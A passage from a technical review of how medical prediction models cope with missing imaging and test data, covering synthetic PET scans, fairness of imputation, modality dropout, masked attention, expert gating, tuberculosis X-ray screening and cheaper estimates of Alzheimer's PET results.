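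This improvement is consistent with the data processing inequality, because a regional average discards most of the FDG-PET scan. Blanking out one brain region at a time in the input showed that the FDG-PET network relied on distant regions, especially the frontal lobe and the sensorimotor cortex. The network evidently used a pattern across the whole brain that the regional average missed. A model trained to predict abnormal tau directly from the whole FDG-PET scan might have done as well without generating an image.

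Two other results fit this explanation. Converting the amyloid scan to a tau scan lowered accuracy at separating healthy participants with high amyloid from those with low amyloid, so the conversion had discarded useful information. And the tau scan generated from FDG-PET separated healthy participants from those with Alzheimer's disease better than the real tau scan did. A faithful copy could not outperform the original, so the generated scan must still contain information about sugar use, and a doctor who read it as a picture of tau would partly be seeing sugar use instead.

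The most useful version of this method is the least relevant to under-resourced patients because it needs FDG-PET, and low-income countries have almost no PET scanners. A hospital without a PET scanner could use only the MRI version, which failed on outside data, and most hospitals in these countries have no MRI scanner either.

Newer studies suggest that MRI can support better estimates. Borhi, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuropathologically validated MRI to tau PET synthesis via Covariate-modulated attention networks*, added readily available patient information to the MRI and found strong agreement with real tau scans in six outside datasets. *Generating synthetic tau-PET scans in Alzheimer's disease from MRI* used data from 5,191 participants in 13 cohorts, including blood tests where available. Its correlations on held-out participants ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. The Mayo network may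 therefore have failed because its training data were narrower, though the blood tests also add information that an MRI lacks.

#### A test with human readers

Synthetic scans could also help a doctor who finds an MRI hard to interpret. In *Bridging Modalities on the Cortex* (2026), a network trained only on ADNI data generated PET images from the MRIs of people at a different institution. Some were healthy, and others had Alzheimer's disease or a form of frontotemporal dementia. A specialist reading the synthetic PET images detected dementia 11.29 percentage points more accurately than a specialist reading the MRIs, and identified which of the three groups a person belonged to 9.67 points more accurately. These gains closed 70% and 50%, respectively, of the gap between MRI and real PET.

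The percentages fit a test on 62 people in which the MRI reader made 12 errors in detecting dementia, the synthetic-scan reader made 5, and the reader of the real PET scans made 2. A difference of seven errors in such a small group is encouraging but uncertain. A nuclear medicine physician read the PET images and a neuroradiologist read the MRIs, so part of the gain could also reflect differences in their skills. Because the synthetic images were made from the MRIs, the result suggests that the network displayed information the neuroradiologist had not used.

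### How researchers have tested these methods

*Utility of Deep Learning to Address Missing Modalities* (Qian, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies of methods for missing medical images, published between January 2013 and May 2025. Researchers generated the missing image in 29 studies (47%), worked with a shared internal representation in 20 (33%), and transferred knowledge from a model trained on complete data in 12 (20%). Accuracy was similar across these approaches, although differences in tasks and data prevented a formal comparison.

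Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. About 60% of the studies used BraTS, a collection of brain-tumour MRIs, and 29% used ADNI. In BraTS, a missing modality is usually one of four kinds of MRI image that the same scanner can produce. A model that generates the fourth kind from the other three may be useful when a patient moves or a scan runs out of time, but it doesn't help a hospital without an MRI scanner. Qian and colleagues note that public datasets tend to leave out noisy and incomplete cases. Only six studies, all on image generation, tested their method on outside data. Only a quarter of the 61 studies had public code, and those on image generation were the least likely to share it.

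The choice of score can also make a method look better than it is. About 41% of the image-generation studies focused on the quality of the generated image, often using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and was typically around 0.93. In the tau study, generated scans from all three inputs scored above 0.9 on a version of this index, even though the scans generated from MRI did little to identify abnormal tau. Because most brains look alike, a generated scan can resemble the real one almost everywhere and still be wrong in the few places that matter for the diagnosis.

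### When similar accuracy hides unequal results

A method of filling in missing data can work well overall but badly for one group. Jeanselme and colleagues studied this problem for missing laboratory results, starting with replacing each missing result with the average for the patient's group. This is fairer than using one average for everyone only if the patients with missing results resemble the others in their group. Many developers assume it is fairer because it respects differences between groups.

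Suppose recorded lactate averages 4 in group B and 2 among all patients, and some patients in group B have no result. If results are missing because the laboratory's machine fails at random, the true average for those patients is also 4. If they are missing because doctors order lactate only for patients who look very ill, the patients without a result are healthier, and their true average might be 1.5.

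| Reason for the missing results | True average of the missing values | Error with group B's average (4) | Error with the overall average (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine fails at random | 4 | 0 | 2 too low |
| Doctors test only patients who look ill | 1.5 | 2.5 too high | 0.5 too high |

The group average is the better choice only if the true average of the missing values is above 3, and so closer to 4 than to 2. The recorded data are identical in both rows, so no analysis of them can determine which average to use. Jeanselme and colleagues prove this in general terms in a 2023 version of their study, and also prove that group averages can widen the gap in error between a disadvantaged group and everyone else.

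They then simulated 100,000 patients in a majority group and 1,000 in a disadvantaged one. The disease was equally common in both groups but affected two measurements differently. They hid half of the second measurement's values among certain patients to imitate the three causes of missing data described earlier (limited access, ill-fitting guidelines and doctors' expectations). They repeated the simulation 100 times.

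No method was fairest in every scenario. Under limited access, filling in missing values with group averages gave the smallest gap in AUROC between groups, while adding flags for missing values made predictions worse for the disadvantaged group. Using group averages instead of overall averages in this scenario changed the disadvantaged group's AUROC by more than 0.1 but barely changed the AUROC for all patients. Under ill-fitting guidelines, ordinary MICE gave the smallest gap. When missingness depended on the result itself, MICE that also used group membership and flags for missing values worked best.

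Jeanselme and colleagues predicted survival from real laboratory results in MIMIC-III. On the first day, Black patients had fewer test orders on average than others (5.24 against 5.86), and publicly insured patients had fewer than privately insured ones (5.67 against 6.11). The number of different tests was almost the same across groups, so the main difference was that some patients had older results.

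The researchers supposed that a hospital gives priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and counted a death as missed if the patient was not in that group. The AUROC was 0.742 with ordinary MICE and 0.738 with MICE that also used ethnicity, a negligible difference. But using ethnicity halved the share of Black patients who received priority, and doubled the gap in missed deaths between Black and other patients, to Black patients' disadvantage. The 2023 version reports a similar reversal with simple averages. The model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among others when it used one average for everyone (AUROC 0.745), but a larger share when it used separate averages by ethnicity (0.744).

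The best method for one group could be the worst for another. Including group membership in MICE gave the smallest gap in missed deaths between women and men, but the largest gaps by ethnicity and insurance. The gap sizes are uncertain because the test set had only about 3,600 patients and each gap depends on the few who died. The study is still good evidence that overall accuracy is a poor guide to fairness. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend that developers try several imputation methods and report how the gaps between groups change.

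Their study concerns individual laboratory results, and the problem is harder when a whole modality is missing. The rural clinic with no X-ray machine has no X-rays from which to calculate a group average or against which to check estimates based on other patients.

### Showing the uncertainty

A generated scan can look as definite as a real one, and a doctor who sees only the final risk estimate may not know that an input was generated. Pan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, warns that imputation can spread systematic errors and argues that a program should show its uncertainty instead of silently generating missing data.

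One way to fill in a missing modality is to generate several estimates of it. Suppose the record of the man with a fever is equally compatible with a clear X-ray, which would put his risk at 0.05, and one showing pneumonia, which would put it at 0.60. A single averaged image would show a faint half-shadow, and the model's prediction from it could be almost anything. If the program instead generates both X-rays and averages the two predictions, it gets about 0.33. It can then show the doctor that the risk is about 0.33 without an X-ray, and that an X-ray would probably move it to 0.05 or 0.60. From that range, the doctor can also see that the X-ray is worth the trouble of a transfer.

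The range covers only the kinds of uncertainty that the program can represent. If patients at his hospital arrive later and sicker than the patients whose X-rays were used to train the generator, every estimate will make them look too healthy, and the range will be both too low and too narrow.

Hou and colleagues propose using uncertainty to decide how much computation a patient needs. A fast model handles most patients, and a diffusion model generates the missing scan for those whose predictions are uncertain. They are still testing this approach. One weakness is that a prediction may be uncertain because the missing scan contains information that the patient's other data lack. More elaborate generation cannot supply that information, so only a real scan would help such a patient.

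Pan recommends that doctors be ready to override the model when its confidence is low or a key modality is missing, and that they log each case so the hospital can review the outcomes. This is a sensible safeguard for the occasional failed upload. But at a clinic that never has the modality, the rule would apply to every patient, and they would all again lack a usable prediction.

*Latent World Recovery for Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026) argues that researchers should focus less on reconstructing absent modalities and more on learning reliable representations from the data that patients do have. Its method combines only the observed modalities, so its predictions don't depend on invented inputs.

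## Training models to accept any subset of inputs

Instead of imputing missing data, developers can train a model to accept whichever modalities a patient has and predict from those alone. For the man with a fever, such a model would use his health record and ignore the empty X-ray slot. Like imputation, this approach can remove mismatch loss but not information loss.

### Modality dropout

Modality dropout, which hides whole modalities at random during training, adapts an older technique called dropout. Dropout switches off individual units of a neural network so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. One training pass works as follows:

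1. Take a patient and list the modalities that the patient has.
2. Hide each of them with a fixed probability, such as 30%. If this hides all of them, draw again.
3. Calculate a prediction from the modalities that remain.
4. Compare the prediction with the patient's outcome and adjust the model's weights.
5. Draw a new mask the next time the same patient comes up.

With four modalities, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible non-empty subsets. If training drops each modality independently 30% of the time, but never all four at once, the model receives all four in only 24% of passes, three in 41%, two in 27% and one in 8%.

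The dropout rate determines how often the model trains on each subset. If each of four inputs is dropped independently 10% of the time, the model would train on a health record alone in about one pass in 1,100 (0.9 × 0.1³), although that may be the only input a rural clinic ever has.

Zheng and colleagues conclude from their MuteBench benchmark that dropout helps within the range of gaps that a model meets in training. This is plausible, but their example, Maestro, is weak evidence for it. Maestro's dropout rate rises to 40% during the first ten rounds of training. On recordings from wearable sensors, its AUROC was 0.956 with every channel, 0.931 with 20% of channels removed and 0.864 with 50% removed. CLIMB, which has no such dropout, lost less at both rates, falling from 0.942 to 0.930 and 0.904. Like every model in the benchmark, Maestro had also met 50% gaps in training, so that rate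 was not outside its training range.

One network has to handle all 15 subsets, which works only if it can change how it uses one modality when another is absent. In the earlier example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂, the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8, and x₂ comes from the X-ray. If the developer replaces x₂ with 0 in 30% of training passes and fits a single pair of weights, the best pair is 1.43 for x₁ and 0.65 for x₂, instead of 1 and 1.

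| Mean squared error | X-ray present | X-ray absent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trained with 30% dropout, one pair of weights | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Trained with 30% dropout, weights that depend on the pattern | 0 | 0.36 |

The single pair of weights is a compromise that makes predictions slightly worse for patients with an X-ray and much better for those without. To match the last row, a model must raise the weight on x₁ from 1 to 1.8 when the X-ray is absent. A neural network can learn to do this if it receives a flag or a mask and has enough data.

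### A separate model for each pattern

Two separate models, one for each availability pattern, would also achieve the result in the last row. This is simple and hard to get wrong, but as the number of modalities grows, each model has too few patients to train on.

Suppose a hospital has records for 10,000 patients. Half of them also have an X-ray, 20% a heart ultrasound and 10% gene-activity data, each independently of the others. That makes eight patterns of available data. If each pattern gets its own model, the record-only model has 3,600 training patients, while the model for patients with the record, ultrasound and gene data but no X-ray has only 100. If 5% of patients have the outcome, that smaller group includes only five cases. With six optional modalities there would be 64 patterns.

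The developer can train each model on everyone who has at least the modalities it needs, ignoring any extra ones. The model that uses the record, ultrasound and gene data would then train on 200 patients and would still learn nothing from the 1,800 who have an ultrasound but no gene data. With modality dropout, every patient with an ultrasound helps to train the same ultrasound encoder, whatever other data they have.

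### Masked attention

A model also needs a way to leave an absent modality out of its calculations. The mask described earlier adds minus infinity to an absent token's score, so that no other token gives it any weight. In an attention layer, however, each token both sends information to the others and collects information from them, and *Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness* (Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda, 2026) points out that the usual mask blocks only the sending. An absent X-ray's slot therefore still fills with a blend of record data, which later layers may treat as an X-ray.

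Their version blocks both directions:

weights = ReLU(softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log m) + log mᵀ)

QKᵀ/√d is the table of scores, with a row for each collecting token and a column for each sending token, and m is 1 for a present token and 0 for an absent one. The term log m is therefore 0 for present tokens, which leaves them unaffected, and minus infinity for absent ones. Adding it inside the softmax makes an absent token's column zero. Adding it outside the softmax turns the absent token's row into minus infinity, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, then makes that row zero.

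If two record tokens have attention scores of 2 and 1 and the X-ray is absent, a record token gives them weights of 73% and 27%. With the usual mask alone, the empty X-ray slot could take in the same blend of record tokens, but with both masks it takes in nothing. The masks also keep this patient's data from affecting the X-ray encoder during training.

The final classifier still has positions reserved for the X-ray and must learn to handle empty ones, so the researchers add modality dropout. When a patient has both modalities, training drops one of them 30% of the time, so 70% of their training passes use both, 15% use only the X-ray and 15% use only the record.

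Caruso and colleagues tested the design on 62,071 patients from the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. Each had a chest X-ray and up to ten clinical variables, such as vital signs and the reason for the visit. The model had to identify 14 findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The table shows the average AUROC when researchers removed a modality from every test patient. The averages are multiplied by 100 and weighted by how common each finding is.

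| Method | Both present | X-ray removed | Record removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked attention with modality dropout | 82.6 | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| Zeros in place of the missing modality | 82.0 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| Largest value from the modalities present | 82.3 | 64.6 | 80.8 |
| A separate model for each pattern | 82.0 | 72.3 | 78.4 |

When X-rays were missing, the new model scored 0.4 points lower than a model trained on records alone, a gap smaller than the variation between test rounds. Almost all of the 10.8-point drop therefore came from losing the information in the X-rays. When records were missing, the new model did better than a model trained on X-rays alone, so training on both seems to have improved its use of the images.

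The table shows two exceptions to the researchers' claim that their method beat the others in every condition. Separate models did as well without X-rays. This fits the argument about data, because tens of thousands of patients are enough to train one model for each pattern of available inputs. The shared model did better when paired data were scarce. After the researchers hid 75% of the X-rays during training, it scored 80.6 on test patients with complete data, against 78.5 for separate models.

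When the researchers filled missing inputs with zeros instead of masking them in the same network, the score when records were missing fell from 80.1 to 55.8. They did not test the network without modality dropout, so it is unclear from this experiment how much dropout added.

### Late fusion with a fallback

Late fusion needs no special training for missing modalities, because the program can use the remaining predictions. Its networks don't depend on each other, so a mismatch between the modalities available in training and in use should cause little loss of performance.

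Caruso and colleagues included this design in their comparison, and its results show a problem that appears only in mixed groups of patients.

| Share of patients without a record | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, average AUROC × 100 | 79.0 | 74.2 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 78.4 |

Lost information cannot explain this pattern, because the score recovers once every patient lacks a record. The researchers attribute the pattern to unstable predictions for rare findings. A simpler explanation is that the two models use different scales. Suppose the X-ray model gives sick patients 0.8 and healthy ones 0.6, while the record model gives them 0.2 and 0.1. A sick patient with both modalities averages 0.5 and ranks below a healthy patient with only an X-ray, who gets 0.6. The combined ranking is therefore wrong, even though sick patients rank above healthy ones within each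 group.

At a hospital where half the patients lack a record, this would prioritize the wrong patients. The remedy is to calibrate the predictions separately for each pattern of missing inputs, so that a predicted risk of 0.5 means the same for everyone. Bakumenko and colleagues did this in their model of death in intensive care, but their method gave some patients tied scores, which made the model worse at ranking patients.

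### Shared and specific features

Pneumonia can raise a patient's temperature and cloud their X-ray, so the record and the image share some information. Some methods separate this shared information from what only one modality contains. ShaSpec, published in 2023, splits each modality's features into a shared set and a specific set. According to Yin and colleagues, training adds two goals to predicting the outcome. The shared features from different modalities should have the same distribution, and a classifier should be able to tell from the specific features which modality they came from. If the X-ray is missing, the model still has the shared features from the record.

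DrFuse (2024) applies a similar split to health records and chest X-rays. It also learns how much weight to give each modality for each disease, since an X-ray matters more for some conditions than for others.

In the running example, when x₂ is missing, shared features can bring the model's error down to 0.36 but no lower, which is also the limit for the best imputation. Measurements with a correlation of 0.8 can arise if each is √0.8 times a common quantity z plus √0.2 times a part of its own. Of this 0.36, 0.20 comes from the part that only the X-ray contains, and the other 0.16 arises because x₁ is an imperfect measurement of z.

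### Experts and gates

In a mixture-of-experts model, a gate gives each sub-network, or expert, a weight for each patient. The weights add up to 1, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. If a modality is absent, the program sets the weights of the experts that need it to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. Suppose the gate gives 0.5 to an MRI expert, 0.3 to a PET expert and 0.2 to an expert for age and education. Without PET, the MRI expert's weight becomes 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and the age and education expert's becomes 0.2/0.7 = 0.29.

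Flex-MoE (2024) trains a router to choose experts according to which modalities each patient has. Rescaling the gates is even simpler, because developers can do it to an existing model trained only on patients with complete data. Two recent studies show the drawbacks of this shortcut.

Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis via Multimodal Fusion of Regional Brain Experts*, trained a model to sort 1,530 research volunteers into those with normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease. Of the model's 29 experts, 14 use MRI measurements of brain regions, 14 use PET measurements of amyloid in the same regions, and one uses age, sex, education, race and ethnicity. All the volunteers in the training data had both scans.

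The model's F1 score was 0.664 with complete data and a little above 0.50 when either the PET or the MRI scan was missing at prediction. After retraining, it scored 0.596 without PET and 0.606 without MRI. Losing the scan's information therefore accounted for about 0.06 or 0.07 of the drop, and the mismatch between training and prediction inputs accounted for up to 0.1. Rescaling the gates recovered less than half of the drop.

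They still did much better than doing nothing. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, scored 0.628 with both scans and near 0.20 with one missing, roughly the score for labelling everyone as healthy. Flex-MoE, also trained here on complete data, scored just under 0.50.

*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and Wu, 2026) describes a similar model for intensive care that uses structured records, clinical notes and chest X-rays. The model has ten routes to a prediction. Three use a single modality, six interpret one modality in light of another (notes in light of the X-ray is a separate route from the reverse), and one combines all three. When a modality is missing, the model removes every route that involves it and rescales the rest.

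The model trained only on patients with all three modalities, using 6,677 intensive-care stays to predict death and 11,230 to identify 25 conditions. It then made predictions with some modalities removed.

| Inputs at prediction | Routes open | AUROC for death | AUROC for conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, notes and X-ray | 10 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Record and notes | 4 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Record and X-ray | 4 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
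| Record only | 1 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Notes only | 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

When notes were missing, the model predicted death better from the record alone (0.76) than from the record and an X-ray (0.70), so a doctor would have got a better prediction by leaving out the X-ray. A well-fitted model cannot lose accuracy by gaining an input, because it can ignore that input. At least 0.06 of the 0.10 drop without notes must therefore be mismatch loss.

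The likely cause is that the trained model gave its largest weight to the route that combines all three modalities, which can't be used for any patient missing one. The remaining routes were trained to contribute only part of a sum, and rescaling their weights doesn't enable them to replace the whole sum.

The losses also differed sharply between conditions. For acute stroke and related disease, the F1 score was 0.61 with all three modalities, 0.60 without the X-ray and 0.12 without notes. Hooman and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to spot keywords in the notes. At a hospital that keeps its notes on paper, the model would be almost useless for stroke, although its overall score for the 25 conditions would fall only from 0.78 to 0.68.

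In MuteBench, mixture-of-experts models also usually lost the most performance when inputs were missing, even after training on data with gaps. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues trained three models on one ECG collection, adapted their final layer to another using complete data, and removed leads only at prediction. With half the leads removed, AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.658 for Flex-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, from 0.766 to 0.753 for ShaSpec, and from 0.832 to 0.799 for CLIMB, which processes each lead independently. One transfer between two collections is limited evidence, but it agrees with the other results.

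### Keeping the weaker modality in use

Training on patients with missing modalities can worsen the modality dominance described earlier. In CareBench, the record encoder trains on nearly four times as many patients as the X-ray encoder. Yin and colleagues argue that this imbalance leaves X-ray features underdeveloped even for patients who have an X-ray.

Two methods from 2025 aim to correct the imbalance. InfoReg, described earlier, slows learning from the health record early in training. AUG is based on boosting, a technique that builds a strong classifier out of weak ones. If the X-ray classifier assigns a 0.3 risk of death to a patient who died, the remaining error is 0.7, and AUG adds another classifier that learns to predict such errors from the X-ray. It repeats this until the weaker modality catches up.

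Modality dropout can have a similar effect, because the model must use the X-ray whenever the record is hidden. Training each encoder separately before joining them also helps, as Khan and colleagues found with heart sounds. Caruso and colleagues did this, then trained the two encoders together at a thousandth of the normal learning rate so that joint training would not undo what each had learned.

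The next table compares these remedies with the earlier designs on all the CareBench stays. Every model trained on stays with and without X-rays.

| Method | What it does without an X-ray | AUPRC for conditions | AUPRC for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records-only Transformer | Never uses one | 0.479 | 0.504 |
| Features joined before a classifier | Zeros | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| SMIL (2021) | Reconstructs X-ray features from the record | 0.447 | 0.478 |
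| MedFuse (2022) | Processes a shorter sequence | 0.469 | 0.508 |
| M3Care (2022) | Borrows features from similar patients | 0.488 | 0.499 |
| UMSE (2023) | Skips the X-ray in attention | 0.455 | 0.438 |
| ShaSpec (2023) | Uses shared features | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| DrFuse (2024) | Uses shared features | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| Flex-MoE (2024) | Chooses experts for the pattern | 0.484 | 0.507 |
| HEALNet (2024) | Updates a common summary from the record | 0.475 | 0.491 |
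| AUG (2025) | Zeros | 0.487 | 0.503 |
| InfoReg (2025) | Zeros | 0.488 | 0.511 |

The eight methods made for missing modalities, from SMIL to HEALNet, averaged 0.473 for conditions and 0.490 for death. Joining the features and filling the gaps with zeros did better on both. Zeros did so much damage in the experiments by Caruso and colleagues because those models were trained on patients with complete data. Here, the training data included thousands of patients with zeros in place of the X-ray features, so the models learned that the zeros meant a missing X-ray. Training on patients with missing data seems to matter more than the method used to handle the gaps, at least with one optional modality and patients from one hospital.

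Besides slowing the loss of accuracy as X-rays became scarcer, balancing brought a small further gain. InfoReg had the best or joint best score in both columns, but it beat simply joining the features by at most about 0.01, a difference a hospital would hardly notice on average.

### Training on a hospital's own gaps

Ruffini and colleagues predicted survival for 179 people at a hospital in Rome who had lung tumours that surgeons could not remove. The dataset was too small to discard any patients, but only 41 had all three inputs: CT scans, microscope slides and clinical variables. (The published counts do not quite agree. Sixty patients had slides and about five lacked a CT scan, which implies that at least 55 had all three.) A model that required every input could have made predictions for only about 23% of the patients, while theirs makes predictions for all of them.

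The researchers trained a separate encoder with masked attention for each modality, using the patients who had that modality. They then froze the encoders, joined their outputs and trained a final network on the whole cohort, leaving the gaps in the hospital's data unchanged.

This design had a C-index of 0.744, compared with 0.733 for early fusion and 0.715 for late fusion. The best single-modality model, which used CT scans, reached 0.702. The scores varied by four or five points between test rounds, so these results don't establish which kind of fusion is best. The main comparisons also lack a model trained only on patients with complete data, which would have measured the benefit of including the other patients.

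When the researchers removed any one modality from all the test patients, the C-index stayed above 0.66. However, a version that used only scans and slides fell to about 0.40 without slides, which is worse than guessing, while a model using scans alone scored 0.688. The drop is odd because about two-thirds of the patients already had no slides, and the version had scored 0.731 across all patients. Each test round had only about 36 patients, so chance may have played a part. Even so, a model trained with missing modalities needs to be tested separately on each pattern of missing inputs.

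### Absence that follows access

A serious objection to modality dropout is that it hides data at random, whereas under-resourced patients miss tests for reasons connected with where they live and what they can afford. Caruso and colleagues acknowledge that their masks do not model why data are missing. If the reason matters, training on random gaps might not prepare a model for these patients.

The objection is weaker for a clinic that has no X-ray machine, because a missing X-ray there is as uninformative about the individual patient as one that a program hides at random. The gaps in a hospital's own data can be a worse guide to the clinic's gaps than random hiding, because a doctor may have skipped the X-ray when the patient looked well.

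Much depends on which patterns of missing inputs the model encounters, as the earlier scanner example shows. The hospital scans only the 500 patients who look ill (risk 20%), not the 500 who look well (risk 4%), and a clinic without a scanner then uses the hospital's model.

| Training data | Risk given to a patient without a scan | Cases predicted at the clinic (120 occur) | Cases predicted among the hospital's unscanned patients (20 occur) |
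|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own gaps | 4% | 40 | 20 |
| The same, with 30% dropout | 7.7% | 77 | 38 |
| The same, with 70% dropout | 10.6% | 106 | 53 |
| Scanned patients only, with dropout | 20% | 200 | 100 |

Modality dropout mixes sicker patients into the group without a scan, so a missing scan becomes a weaker sign that a patient is less ill. The clinic's predictions improve, but the hospital's get worse. Applying dropout only to patients with complete data has the opposite problem, because it assumes that everyone without a scan is as ill as the people doctors chose to scan. The studies by Caruso, Hooman and Zhuang and their colleagues all used patients with every modality in their main tests.

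A developer could avoid the compromise by giving the model two codes for a missing scan, "not ordered" and "not available". During training, the developer would code a random share of all patients as "not available" and hide any scans they had. These patients have an average risk of 12%, so the model would learn to predict that risk when a scan is unavailable, which gives 120 cases at the clinic. It would still predict a 4% risk for hospital patients whose doctors saw no need for a scan. This method requires the hospital to record why a test is missing, and it assumes that the clinic's patients resemble the hospital's. If the clinic's patients arrive later and sicker, the predictions will still be too low.

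Random dropout also produces different combinations of missing modalities than real shortages do. A clinic with no laboratory, no X-ray machine and no electronic notes lacks three modalities at once, for every patient. With four modalities and independent dropout at 30%, that pattern occurs in only 2% of training passes. Training that hides one modality at a time may never reproduce linked losses, such as the slides and pathologist's variables that are both missing when there is no pathology laboratory. Zheng and colleagues list such correlated failures among the conditions their benchmark does not test. Developers who know which tests a group of clinics offers can instead hide the combinations of modalities those clinics lack, so that the model trains most on the patterns it will be used with.

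## Building around the tests a clinic has

Even a model that handles missing tests well loses whatever information those tests would have added. Developers can instead build models around tests that most clinics have, or use those tests to estimate the result of a costly one. Health services can reserve the costly test for patients whose treatment depends on it, or bring it to the clinic.

### Models that need only common inputs

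The simplest way to avoid a missing modality is to build a model that doesn't require it. This can reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. In the prostate-cancer competition, the three models that used neither scans nor digitised slides ranked highest. Some useful inputs need no equipment, such as the self-reported conditions that raised sensitivity in All of Us.

A simple model can also make predictions more equal without helping anyone. In the earlier example, a model found 780 of 1,000 cases in group A and 700 in group B, where more patients lacked a modality. If a simpler model that detects 70% of cases in both groups replaces it, the gap disappears, but only because the new model finds 80 fewer cases in group A and no more in group B. Hospitals that can run both models do better to use the simple one only when a modality is missing, which finds 790 cases in group A and 750 in group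 B.

### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis screening is a well-documented use of a single-input model. The disease often shows on an X-ray before the patient feels ill. According to *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa*, X-rays were abnormal in an average of 83% of confirmed cases across 17 surveys. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended software as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 or over. The software gives each X-ray a score, and people who score above a threshold provide a sputum sample for a molecular test to confirm the disease. The software can run offline on a local server, and health workers can take battery-powered X-ray machines to places without a hospital.

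*Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025) describes a Médecins Sans Frontières programme in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. More than 60% of the people with confirmed tuberculosis had reported no symptoms, so screening by symptoms alone would have missed them. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) reports the programme's first-year results. *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (The Pioneer, 2026) covers a larger programme in Delhi's slums. *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that took X-ray machines to villages in Lesotho and neighbourhoods in South Africa.

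| | Manila | Delhi | Lesotho and South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 14,739 | 168,568 | 20,023 |
| Share flagged for a sputum test | Under 25% to 37.5% | 10.9% | 23% |
| Confirmed cases | 633 | 877 | 72 |
| Confirmed cases per 1,000 screened | 43 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

These programmes found many cases, but their counts don't show how many they missed, because people below the threshold did not usually have a sputum test. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding* (Vijayan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled sensitivity estimate of 87% (interval 78% to 96%). Vijayan, Nair and colleagues work for Qure.ai, which makes the software used in Delhi.

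The results depend heavily on the threshold, which programmes may set partly according to how many sputum tests they can carry out. In Manila, staff raised it from 25 to 28 and later to 32. At 28, about 326 of every 1,000 people screened needed a sputum test, and tests confirmed tuberculosis in 49. At 32, fewer than 250 needed a test, and 42 had confirmed tuberculosis. If the people screened were similar in both periods, the higher threshold saved at least 76 tests per 1,000 people and missed seven more cases. A programme with fewer test cartridges would have to set the threshold even higher and would miss more cases with the same software.

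X-ray equipment also affects the scores. Reither and colleagues recalculated the thresholds for each country's machines, yet the software still flagged 9.3% of people in South Africa and 30.2% in Lesotho. Min and colleagues add that a poor image can produce an unreliable score, and that the software is less accurate for people with HIV or previous tuberculosis. In the trial in Lesotho and South Africa, 23% of participants had HIV.

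Even a single-input model needs the patient to be present and a confirmatory test to follow. In that trial, 36% of the adults in the participating households were absent when the team visited. In Delhi, 1,511 of the people flagged did not complete the sputum test. If tuberculosis was as common among them as among those who completed it, about 79 cases went unconfirmed. Trust may also matter. Carnimeo, in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, reports that staff in Manila could screen more people with the software, but community members had mixed views of its reliability.

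### Estimating an expensive test from cheaper data

Predicting a test result is useful when treatment or another decision depends on it. If the doctor only wants to know the patient's risk of an outcome, a model can predict the outcome directly.

Doctors assessing Alzheimer's disease often want to know whether a PET scan would show abnormal levels of amyloid or tau. In 2025, Jasodanand and colleagues built a framework that estimates both from demographic details, health history, genetics, memory and thinking tests, physical and neurological examinations, and MRI. They trained it on seven cohorts with 12,185 participants. In *Physical activity in preclinical Alzheimer disease*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 0.79 for amyloid and 0.84 for tau, and say that the evaluation included outside datasets. Wang and Lai's team caution that these research cohorts differ from people in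 the community in their health and in the data available for them.

An AUROC of 0.79 is lower than doctors need to decide who should have a scan. For blood tests used this way, the Alzheimer's Association's 2025 guideline for specialist clinics sets a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears). A blood test needs 90% on both to replace a PET scan. If the scores of people with and without amyloid follow bell curves of equal width, the framework's specificity at 90% sensitivity would be about 44%. Among 1,000 people, half with amyloid, doctors using the framework would send about 730 for a scan, compared with 575 using a blood test that just met the guideline. Under the same assumption, meeting the guideline requires an AUROC of about 0.92, and replacing the scan requires about 0.97.

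Blood tests for p-tau217, a form of the protein tau, can come much closer to these targets because they measure the disease process itself. Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease*, describe them as nearly as accurate as spinal-fluid tests for detecting amyloid, at low to moderate cost. In this case, adding a cheap test helps a clinic more than improving the model it uses on its existing data.

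Bülbül, Baytaş and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Multimodal Machine Learning for Risk Enrichment Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum*, compared models that used different types of data from 474 patients at a memory clinic in Istanbul, about 40% of whom had an FDG-PET scan. The models separated Alzheimer's disease from mild impairment with an AUROC of 0.74 using clinical and laboratory data, 0.80 when MRI was added and 0.87 when PET was added too. The gain from PET is probably overstated, because the researchers trained and tested the PET model only on patients who had the scan, and PET findings had supported the Alzheimer's diagnoses the model was predicting. They then used the PET model to pick out the highest-risk patients with mild impairment. That ranking requires a PET scan, so it cannot help a clinic decide whom to send for one.

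### Ordering the costly test only when it could change treatment

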